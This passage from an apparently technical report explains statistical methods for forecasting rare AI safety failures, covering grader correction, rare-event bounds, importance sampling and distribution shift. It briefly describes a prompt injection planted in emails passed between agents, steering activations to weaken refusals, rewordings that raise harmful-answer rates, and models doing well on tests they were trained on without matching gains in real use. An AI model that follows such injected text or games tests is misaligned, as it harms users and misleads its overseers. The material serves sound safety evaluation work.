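For a figure on savings, we have to turn to robotics. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested how well two programs could control a robot arm to pick up toy kitchen items. They made 3D models of about 120 real objects, so that every real trial had a simulated counterpart with the same object in nearly the same position. They also added hundreds of simulated trials with other objects.

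| Robot program and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task, five positions | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General-purpose, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General-purpose, three of those positions | about −0.05 | none |

The second and third rows cover the same program and simulator and differ only in a fourth starting position, which was harder both in reality and in simulation. The simulator apparently distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but couldn't predict which objects would cause trouble within the easy ones. A good correlation on a varied set of tasks may therefore disappear on a narrower set.

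The savings are also smaller than the roughly 52% and 35% that the ρ² rule suggests for the first two correlations. Badithela and colleagues didn't tune the weight λ, and they used wider intervals that are guaranteed for any sample size. Their extra simulated objects came from online libraries instead of the same collection as the real ones, so the requirement of a common population held only approximately. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same pairing for fine robotic tasks, with a more photorealistic simulation.

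Savings with simulated users probably couldn't be much larger for tasks that end in success or failure, because luck partly decides the outcomes. Suppose that tasks' true success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and that a simulator knows each rate exactly. It still can't predict whether a particular person will succeed on a task with a 50% success rate. The correlation between its prediction and a single human result is then 0.58, so it could save at most a third of the human trials. If the tester simulates each task only once instead of averaging many runs, the correlation drops to 0.33 and the saving to 11%. Badithela and colleagues averaged 20 slightly different simulated runs for each real starting position, and testers who use simulated users should likewise average many runs per task.

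A grader has an advantage here because it judges the same response an expert would. A simulation produces a different conversation, which may fail when the real one didn't. For failures that occur a few times per 100,000 responses, a simulated conversation would almost never predict which real one fails, so pairing the two would save almost nothing.

### Correcting the grader's mistakes

A forecast can also be wrong because the grader miscounts failures. If the tester knows how often this happens, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test can correct the total. Let θ be the true failure rate and p the share of responses that the grader flags. The grader's sensitivity q₁ is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity q₀ is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. The flagged responses consist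 of real failures and false alarms:

$$p = q_1\,\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If a grader flags 10% of responses, catches 80% of failures and passes 95% of acceptable responses, the true failure rate is (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 6.7%. The tester estimates the 80% and 95% rates by having people label a calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both estimates, and shows how to divide the labelling between failures and acceptable responses to narrow the interval.

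The correction is unreliable when the grader is poor. The denominator is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags failures and acceptable responses equally often. With a sensitivity and specificity of 55% each, it is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. Graders that do little better than chance on adversarial attacks are in roughly this position, and no formula can make their scores reliable.

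When failures are rare, a small error in the grader's estimated specificity can also cause a large relative error in the corrected rate. The grader in the earlier example wrongly flagged 20 harmless responses per 100,000, which raised the measured production rate from 10 to 30 per 100,000. The formula recovers the true rate of 10 if the tester knows the specificity is exactly 99.98%. If the tester instead uses 99.97%, the corrected rate is 0, and with 99.99% it is 20. Measuring specificity precisely enough to estimate the production rate to within 5 per 100,000 would take about 320,000 labelled harmless responses.

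People have much less work to do if they read only the responses that the grader flagged. At 30 flags per 100,000, 700,000 responses produce 210 flags, which a small team can check. If 70 are real failures, the rate is 10 per 100,000, give or take about 2. This removes the false alarms but not the missed failures. To look for those, the tester also has to read some of the responses that the grader passed.

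Reusing a correction across models saves the expense of new labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a tester can measure a grader's sensitivity and specificity once and apply them to several models, but only if the grader makes mistakes equally often on all of them. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need this assumption, but it requires new labels for each model. OpenAI suspected that its fabricated-facts grader was affecting GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently, which is a reason to collect new labels when the comparison between two models matters.

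Both methods also treat the human labels as correct. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) manually checked 200 reference answers in BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, and found that 34% were wrong. They estimate that with this much error, nobody can reliably tell the top-ranked system from the next 20. A grader calibrated on such answers would reproduce their mistakes, and its confidence interval would not account for them.

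### Putting the uncertainties into one interval

A forecast made from a test may need a correction for the grader and another for the difference between test and deployment. Each adds uncertainty. If the corrections multiply the test rate and their errors are independent, the variances add on the log scale:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{sampling}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{grader}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{transfer}}^2$$

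Suppose a replay of 100,000 conversations contains 20 failures, and the tester estimates that the grader's corrected count has a standard error of 20%. Suppose also that half of all forecasts from replay to production are off by more than 1.5×, the median error in OpenAI's study. If those errors are normal on the log scale, their σ is 0.60.

| Source of uncertainty | σ on the log scale | 95% interval, each way |
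|---|---|---|
| Sampling (20 failures) | 0.22 | 1.6× |
| Grader | 0.20 | 1.5× |
| Transfer to deployment | 0.60 | 3.2× |
| All three | 0.67 | 3.7× |

The forecast is then 20 per 100,000, with an interval from 5 to 75. Sampling noise alone would give an interval from 13 to 31. Replaying ten times as many conversations would reduce the total uncertainty only from a factor of 3.7 in either direction to a factor of 3.5, because most of it comes from the transfer from replay to production.

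Past forecast errors already include the sampling noise in those forecasts, so the example counts that noise twice and is somewhat too pessimistic unless the tester removes it first. Past errors don't include mistakes the grader made equally in the test and in production, so grader error needs its own line.

The normal curve, however, understates the chance of large errors. With a σ of 0.60, an error of 21× would occur less than once in a million forecasts, yet it occurred among the 60 in OpenAI's study. Using the ranks of the past errors, as Tan and Zrnic do, avoids this problem. With 60 past errors, a 95% interval has to reach from the largest overestimate to the largest underestimate, so the upper end of the example would be over 400 per 100,000 instead of 75. This method still treats the 60 forecasts as exchangeable, although they come from only three releases and 20 kinds of failure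 with very different forecasting records. A developer would do better to calculate separate intervals for failures that depend on tools and those that don't, though each interval would then be based on fewer past errors.

When the errors in the cheap estimate and the correction may not be independent, the tester can split the permitted chance of error between them. An overall 95% interval allows a 5% chance of error, so the tester might calculate an interval for the cheap estimate with a 0.5% chance of error and one for the correction with a 4.5% chance, then add the two margins. The chance that at least one interval misses is at most 5%, however the errors are related. Badithela and colleagues tested one version that splits the chance of error in these proportions, and Tan and Zrnic use the same principle with three parts.

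Adding the margins is safe, but it makes the result less precise. In the example with 10,000 cheap verdicts and 500 true ones, it gives 2.4% ± 1.5 points. That margin is wider than the ± 1.1 from adding the variances, and even wider than the ± 1.3 from ignoring the cheap verdicts. The two samples in that example are independent, so the tester should add the variances.

Once a model is in use, the developer can compare the forecast with the first real data. Tan and Zrnic suggest calculating one interval from the real data and one from the synthetic data, dividing the permitted chance of error between them, and reporting only their overlap. If the intervals don't overlap, either an unlikely event has occurred or one of the assumptions behind the correction is false, and the developer should rely on the real data while finding out which.

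## What can a test say about failures too rare to appear in it?

If a test finds no failures, multiplying the measured failure rate by any correction factor still gives zero. Tests often miss the most serious failures in this way, because they tend to be rare. A developer can then ask how common a failure could be without showing up in the test, or try to estimate rates too low to measure by counting.

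### How much does a clean result rule out?

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the test distribution. Its chance of getting through n independent prompts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

$$(1-p_{\max})^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is where the limit of 0.57% for 520 prompts comes from. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass the test 59% of the time, and the developer then couldn't tell it from a model that never fails.

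Kaur uses this calculation to work out sample sizes. Kaur's employer, a security company, may have an interest in finding existing tests too small, but the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and anyone can check it with a calculator.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts show no failure | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Prompts per model needed to detect a halving |
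|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | about 3,700 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | about 37,000 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | about 370,000 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | about 3.7 million |

The last column shows how many prompts are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a new model fails half as often as the old one. Kaur gives the figure for a 1% failure rate, and the others come from the same standard formula. Showing that a failure has become half as common takes about 12 times as many prompts as showing that it exists. If the old model fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.5%, a comparison on AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect the improvement only 23% of the time.

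A skilled attacker may provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign doesn't succeed against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A tester using fixed prompts to distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% one would need about 4,400 prompts without a model failure to get the same evidence. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, an unsuccessful campaign lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

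Testers have to learn these success rates by running the campaign against models they already know to be safe or unsafe, and developers rarely report having done so. A hundred attempts by one expert who learns from each count as a single trial. Even a good campaign can't show how often ordinary users will run into the failure.

Testing more prompts tightens the bound on the failure rate only for the distribution the test prompts came from. Without an assumption linking that distribution to real use, even 30,000 prompts with no failures put no limit on the failure rate in real use.

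### Prompts that share a template

The bound also requires independent prompts. Testers often write a few templates and fill in different details, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if prompts from one template are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always produce the same result. With m prompts per template, the usual correction is

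$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a tester writes 520 prompts from 20 templates, 26 from each, and ρ is 0.1. The effective sample size is then 149, and using it in the formula raises the upper bound from 0.57% to 2.0%.

Kaur warns against this shortcut because the effective sample size only approximates how clustering affects the variance. She recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate. In this example, the model gives a bound of about 1.2%. The shortcut's bound is too high here, but ignoring the templates gives a bound about half what it should be.

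Testers can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every prompt has the same result whether or not the templates matter. They have to take ρ from an earlier model that sometimes failed, or assume a value. In the worst case, where ρ is 1, the 520 prompts count as only 20 independent ones, and the bound rises to 14%.

### What could OpenAI's audit have missed?

Kaur's calculation applies to a failure that the tester has already defined. A search for new kinds of failure needs a different calculation. Williams and colleagues ran such a search on about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's production traffic and found no new kinds. Before looking at the results, they had calculated how common a new failure would have to be for the search to find it.

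They assumed that the search would detect any new failure that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds of failure and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any that was above the threshold. Splitting that 5% equally leaves 0.5% for each kind, so the threshold is the smallest rate θ for which

$$\Pr\bigl[\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\ \theta) < 10\bigr] \;\le\; \frac{0.05}{10}$$

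The answer is 0.00286%, or about one conversation in 35,000. A failure at this rate would occur 20 times in the sample on average, so fewer than ten occurrences would be very unlikely. At half this rate, it would occur ten times on average and have only a 54% chance of occurring at least ten times.

The limit of ten new kinds of failure hardly affects the threshold, since allowing for 100 would raise it to only about 0.0034%. Sample size matters much more. With the same requirements, a search of 200,000 replayed conversations before release would have a threshold of 0.01%. Five of the 20 kinds of failure that OpenAI tracked in GPT-5.4, including extremism and self-harm, had production rates below 0.01%.

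It is harder to justify the assumption that the search never misses a failure that occurs ten times. Finding ten similar conversations among 700,000 is difficult when nobody knows what they have in common. Williams and colleagues call the evidence from calculator hacking limited. If the search finds a pattern only when it occurs at least 100 times, the threshold is several times higher.

Many failures could still occur after a perfect search. In a product with a million conversations a day, a failure whose rate is just below the threshold would occur about 28 times a day.

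### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A test can provide information about rare failures even if none occurs in it. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a prompt that the model refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, measured the probability of a harmful answer to each prompt and used the highest probabilities to forecast what would happen with many more prompts.

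Let p be the probability that the model fails on a given prompt. Jones and colleagues convert it into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls exponentially once ψ is high enough. On a logarithmic scale, this share is then a straight line, b − aψ. If we write pₙ for the failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, it follows that

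$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-1/a}, \qquad C = e^{-b/a}$$

This is the scaling law. To estimate a and b, the researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

For example, suppose the fitted line gives a failure probability of one in a million for the worst prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. The natural logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 fails about 0.2% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. The forecast is then that some users will find a prompt that fails fairly often, even though nothing failed in the test.

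Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, they had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. They fitted the law to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts covered up to 900 times as many prompts as the fit used.

The scaling law's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the scaling law. In a safety test, overestimating the risk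 is usually less harmful than underestimating it.

A developer may care more about the chance that at least one response in the whole deployment fails. That chance can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up. Forecasts of this chance from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

Most of these results are about the probability that the model writes one particular harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling responses. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key word. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt's failure probability would exceed 50%.

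The forecast assumes that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from the same set of generated prompts. They didn't check the forecasts against real traffic. They suggest taking the test set from past conversations or a small trial release, but point out that attackers may adapt to a new model and users may find new uses for it.

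They also think the method could extend to billions of prompts. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by six orders of magnitude, twice as many as in any of their tests, and the effect of a small error in the slope grows with the distance.

### Making one prompt fail more often

If a prompt produces only one failure in thousands of responses, measuring its failure probability directly requires a very large number of responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number with importance sampling, which means sampling from a distribution where failures are common and then correcting for how much more common they are.

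They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations in a direction that weakens its refusals. For a prompt x, let π(y|x) be the probability that the original model writes the response y, let u(y|x) be the same for the unsafe version, and let h(y) be 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The original model's failure probability is then

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim u}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{u(y\mid x)}\,h(y)\right]$$

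Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 20% of the time and is 2,000 times as likely as the original model to write each of those answers. In 500 responses, it produces about 100 harmful ones. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the estimate for the original model is 0.05 failures in 500 responses, or one in 10,000. A tester who sampled 500 responses from the original model would most likely see no failures.

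The unsafe version mustn't differ too much from the original. If it writes harmful answers that the original would almost never write, most of the weights are close to zero and a few large ones determine the result. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the two models' word probabilities for the first part of the response and use only the original for the rest.

On 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, the method gave about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary samples per request, using at most a tenth as many samples. This comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, some as low as five in a trillion, because the researchers left out requests for which the 10,000 samples contained no failures.

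The 10,000 samples also show that testing one response per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, one of five small open models tested, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely response. With 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. It answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B when both had only a few attempts, but more once they had over 1,000.

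Some of these harmful answers may be grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer within 10,000 attempts, even from a safe model. Importance sampling doesn't remove this problem, because it uses the same grader.

The most important result for forecasting real use is that rewording a request can greatly change how likely a model is to fail. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to get around refusals. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised the failure probability of Microsoft's Phi-4 from less than one in a million to 19%. Because this was the worst of 25, a typical rewording changes the probability much less. But users word their requests in far more than 25 ways, so an accurate failure probability for one wording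 may be a poor guide to the others.

They then used the failure probabilities of 30% of the rewritten requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. However, if they split the rewritten requests at random, as their description suggests, both groups contain versions of the same 309 requests. The test then shows that the method can handle new wordings but leaves its performance on new subjects unexamined.

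The method estimates f(x) for one prompt at a time, so it requires no assumptions about which prompts users send. To get a deployment rate, a developer would have to weight each estimate by how common its prompt is. Angell and colleagues didn't check any forecast against real traffic, and they call estimating failure rates on realistic everyday prompts a valuable next step. They also needed access to the model's internals, which outside testers lack for most commercial models.

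### Searching for the inputs that fail

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applies importance sampling to the inputs instead of the responses. The tester searches for inputs that are likely to cause a failure, samples them more often, and gives each one a lower weight to compensate. The weight is Q(x)/G(x), where Q(x) is the probability of drawing input x from the original distribution and G(x) is the probability of drawing it in the new sample.

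Wu and Hilton tested this on very small language models with one to four layers. A "failure" meant that the model predicted a particular token (a word or part of one) as the most likely to come next. The inputs were strings of random tokens, such as fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. Wu and Hilton found the true failure rates, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

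Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates. Other methods fit a distribution to the model's internal activations or outputs and extrapolate to values that never occurred in the sample. These were less accurate, but they don't require anyone to find an input that makes the model fail. This could matter if a model fails only on inputs that are practically impossible to find by searching, such as those containing a secret password.

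Calculating the weights requires the exact probability of every input. Wu and Hilton knew it because they had defined the distribution themselves, but nobody knows the probability that a user will type a given message. They suggest using a language model to generate the inputs, since it can calculate the probability of anything it writes. The result would be a failure rate on generated text, which may not carry over to real use. Wu and Hilton made no comparison with real traffic, and their inputs don't resemble it.

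If the search finds no failing input, the estimate is zero. This estimate is less informative than finding no failures in an ordinary test, because the rule of three no longer applies. A failing input that the search missed may be rare in the new sample but common in the original distribution, and it would then have a very large weight.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that this happens often for the rarest failures. It also points out that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates before scoring them. A developer couldn't make this adjustment, because it would still be trying to find out the true rate.

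Parulekar and Liu propose a method that approaches the failure in steps. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the failure, generates variations of them, and repeats. If one in ten is kept at each step and it takes seven steps to reach the failure, the estimated probability is 0.1⁷, or one in 10 million. The method doesn't need to find an actual input, but it relies on an approximate model of which activations are typical.

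On the same small models, the newer method was usually more accurate than the best earlier method based on activations when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tends to guess too high. A developer therefore has to decide which mistake is worse before choosing a method. These experiments also used artificial inputs and no real traffic.

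### Could these methods use real conversations?

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues cite all three earlier studies as possible ways to extend replay to rarer failures. They propose oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong, which would find more of these failures. Unlike Wu and Hilton's method, this doesn't require knowing the probability of any message.

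If all such failures fall within a group that makes up one in 1,000 conversations, a filter that takes little compute might be able to pick out that group. Suppose it can, and the new model fails in one in 10,000 of the group's conversations. Replaying 100,000 of them would produce about ten failures, and dividing the group's failure rate by 1,000 would give the overall rate of one in 10 million. The filter would have to search 100 million conversations to find those 100,000, but the new model would have to answer only the ones it found.

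The estimate depends on the filter. Suppose the tester also replays a million conversations that the filter passed over and finds no failures. By the rule of three, up to three in a million such conversations could still fail, which is 30 times the estimated rate. To lower this limit to one in 10 million, the tester would have to replay about 30 million ordinary conversations. Oversampling can make the estimate much more precise for failures that the tester knows where to look for, but it does little to rule out failures elsewhere. Williams and colleagues also warn that if a new tool makes a new failure possible, old conversations may not trigger it, however the tester selects them.

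## When does a correction become unreliable?

A developer fits a correction to data it already has, then applies that correction where it has no data. This works only as long as the relation between test results and real use stays the same. If that relation changes, the corrected number will look just as precise, so the developer needs separate checks to detect the change.

### Too few inputs of the right kind

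A reweighted test can depend on far fewer inputs than it contains. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The weight w of an input is its kind's share of deployment inputs divided by its kind's share of test inputs. The effective sample size equals the number of inputs when all weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one input has nearly all the weight.

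Take the test of 900 hostile and 100 ordinary prompts, reweighted to traffic that is 99.9% ordinary. Each hostile prompt has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.0011, and each ordinary one has a weight of 0.999 ÷ 0.1, or 9.99. The sum of the weights is 1,000 and the sum of their squares is about 9,980, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{1{,}000^2}{9{,}980} \approx 100$$

The 1,000 prompts are worth about as much as 100 from real traffic. A developer can calculate this before running the model at all.

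But the effective sample size takes no account of inputs that are missing from the test. Suppose that 1% of requests are in Welsh and that a test has 1,000 English prompts that perfectly match the rest of the traffic. Every weight is the same and the effective sample size is 1,000, but no weighting can show how the model handles Welsh. If m is the share of deployment inputs whose kind is missing from the test, and R_c is the failure rate on all the others, then

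$$(1-m)\,R_c \;\le\; R_P \;\le\; (1-m)\,R_c + m$$

If R_c is 0.03% and m is 1%, the deployment rate could be between 0.03% and 1.03%. To estimate m, the developer can sort a random sample of recent real inputs into the test's categories and find the share that fits none.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) ran into a related problem with responses. They tried to use an old model's responses to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, to estimate how well other models would do. They gave more weight to responses that the model being evaluated was more likely to write. The effective sample size was sometimes below 1% of the actual one. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but with the reweighted scores they still picked the better of two models only 47% of the time, no better than chance. When they instead had each model write new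 responses and scored those with a calibrated grader, they picked the better model 94% of the time.

The researchers attribute the failure to poor coverage. They recommend that at least 70% of the old responses be typical of the new model, but for models that differed from the old one, only 19% to 49% were. The weights may also have been wrong. Even for a copy of the old model, where all weights should have been equal, the effective sample size was only 26% of the actual one before smoothing. In either case, smoothing improved the diagnostic without adding any information.

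### Rates that move while the model stays the same

A developer fits a correction by comparing test results with production rates from a particular period. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in weekly rates within a deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes came between models. A correction fitted to one week's traffic could therefore be as wrong a month later as if the developer had released a typical new model.

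They caution that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so the variation may not come from users. Some of it may also be noise. The GPT-5.2 sample has about 200,000 conversations over roughly seven weeks, or 27,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from this sample, a failure at a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice a week, so its measured rate could easily double by chance.

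By replaying the same set of old conversations through the live product every week, a developer can find out whether the product or its users changed. If the failure rate on these conversations changes by more than chance would explain, the product has changed. If only the production rate changes, people are probably sending different messages. Fitting the correction separately to each of several weeks of data shows how much it varies, and the published interval should include that variation.

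### New cases, old threshold

In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a filter for AI agents that email each other. An attacker can plant an instruction in one email that the agents then pass on. DonkeyRail looks for this by measuring how closely the wording of a reply matches the emails the agent has retrieved. But a reply can also match closely because a user had good reason to ask the agent to quote an email.

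For each of two models, Xiao set the filter's threshold using 192 legitimate replies. The rule allowed at most three false alarms on these replies, and there were none. Xiao then applied the thresholds to 192 more legitimate replies per model, with new request templates and email formats. The filter flagged 15 replies by GPT-6 Luna (7.8%) and 69 by GPT-6.1 Sol (35.9%). If the new replies had come from the same distribution as the old ones, the expected rate would have been at most about 2%.

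In an earlier experiment, where the calibration and test replies shared templates, the calibrated threshold raised no false alarms in testing. A developer who split the data at random would therefore have concluded that the threshold was reliable. Because Xiao changed the templates and the formats together, we can't tell which caused the false alarms. The emails were also synthetic, and half the tasks asked for quotation or reuse, so neither percentage is an estimate for real inboxes.

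A developer can check a correction by fitting it on some templates, sources or weeks and testing it on the rest, instead of holding out random cases. Xiao's 192 calibration replies came from only 24 templates, so they contained much less information about new templates than 192 replies from separate templates would have.

### A different share of failures

Some corrections work only if failures are as common in the new data as in the data used to fit them. Suppose a grader catches 80% of failures and passes 95% of acceptable responses. The developer has people label a calibration set in which half the responses are failures. The grader flags 42.5% of the responses, so its estimate of the failure rate is 7.5 percentage points too low.

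In deployment, 10% of responses are failures and the grader flags 12.5%. If the developer adds the 7.5-point correction, as in prediction-powered inference, the result is 20%, much further from the true rate than the uncorrected 12.5%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the true rate, (0.125 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 10%, because the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* warns that calibration sets are often built to study a grader's mistakes, so their share of failures can easily differ from the share in realistic data.

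A medical study shows how adjusting predictions for a changed death rate can itself cause harm. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a system that predicts which lung cancer patients will die within two years. It clears low-risk patients without human review and sends the others to a doctor. In a new group of 123 patients, 28 died within two years, a lower share than in the training data. Li and colleagues shifted all the predicted risks so that their average matched the new death rate.

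After the correction, the share of patients sent for review fell from 100% to 42.5%, but the system cleared 39% of the patients who went on to die within two years. Coverage barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. Coverage is how often the system's set of possible outcomes includes the true one.

Coverage hides this because most patients survive. If a share π of cases are deaths and the system may be wrong on a share α of all cases, then in the worst case all its errors are on patients who die. It is then guaranteed to be right on only

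$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{\pi} = 1 - \frac{0.10}{0.228} \approx 56\%$$

of them. For rare AI failures, this guarantee is worth nothing. If failures make up 1% of responses and the method may be wrong on 5%, it can miss every failure and still meet its target.

The evidence comes from one small group of patients, which Li and colleagues split at random 200 times. The problem also depends on the model. With or without the correction, a second model, based on features of medical images, cleared about 41% of the patients who died.

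Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, reports a larger failure, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a change in the share of positive cases. Recalibration on a dataset where 62.5% of patients had kidney disease brought the average calibration error of most of the five models close to zero. In a group where 23.7% had the disease, the error was 0.68 to 0.76, about what you would get by telling every patient that they certainly had the disease. But seven of the 24 inputs were missing for these patients, and the models could no longer rank them by risk much better than chance, which a change in the share of sick patients wouldn't cause by itself.

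To catch this kind of error, a developer can have people label a small random sample from deployment. It should then report the correction's accuracy separately for failures and for acceptable responses, since a good average can hide poor results on failures.

### A different model

A grader correction can become unreliable when a tester applies the same one to two model families. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The correction more than doubled the error, and the interval wrongly excluded a Gemma lead.

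Sharing one correction between Gemma and Qwen was unreliable because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. The study measures a grader's quality by J, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, which is 1 for a perfect grader. J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference clearly excluded zero. A tester who had calculated J for each model would have known not to use the same correction for both.

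However, a small difference in J doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero. The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate labels for each model reduced the estimated gap to 0.9 points.

A grader can misjudge a new model even if the prompts are identical, for example because it scores long answers too highly and the new model writes longer ones. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend getting reliable labels for a small sample of each new model's responses and testing whether the calibrated grader's average error is still zero. In their experiment, the old calibration passed for three new configurations and failed for a model they had deliberately made unhelpful, which was an easy case to catch. Smaller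 errors are harder to detect. In the earlier example of prediction-powered inference, 500 labelled cases gave a margin of about one percentage point on the grader's average error. An error of half a percentage point could therefore pass the check, even though it would be a quarter of a 2% failure rate.

New tools also make a correction unreliable, because they add failures that no earlier model could have had. Calculator hacking, for instance, requires a browser. Suppose users use a new tool in 2% of conversations and the model misuses it in 1% of those. That adds 20 failures per 100,000 conversations, and a correction factor learned from models without the tool can't account for them. Williams and colleagues say their results shouldn't be taken as evidence that replay can handle sudden changes in a model's abilities. A developer can replay the same conversations with and without the new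 tool, but it won't know how often people use the tool until after release.

### Training aimed at the test

When a developer trains a model to do well on a test, the test score can improve much more than behaviour in real use. In the worked example with hostile and ordinary prompts, suppose that training reduces failures on hostile prompts from 10% to 1% and leaves ordinary prompts at 0.02%. The test rate falls tenfold, to 0.9%, but the deployment rate only falls from 0.03% to 0.021%. Dividing the new test rate by the old factor of 300 would give a forecast of 0.003%, a seventh of the true rate. If the model had only memorised the test, rather than improving on hostile prompts, the deployment rate wouldn't have fallen at all.

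OpenAI's figures include changes of this kind. The failure rate on Challenging Prompts about sexual content involving minors fell from 8.7% for GPT-5.1 to 0.9% for GPT-5.2, while the failure rate in production fell from 9.4 to 7.2 per 100,000. Applying a correction factor calculated from GPT-5.1 would have given a forecast of about 1 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues don't say that OpenAI trained on these prompts. The same pattern would appear if GPT-5.2 handled difficult requests better in general and most production failures came from easier ones. No published study appears to have measured how training aimed at a test changes a correction factor.

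A developer can detect memorisation by writing twice as many prompts as it needs and withholding a random half from everyone who trains the model. If the model does much better on the shared half, the old correction factor no longer applies. This check won't detect training that improves behaviour only on prompts in the test's style, because both halves have that style. The developer needs real traffic to detect that.

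### Users who adapt

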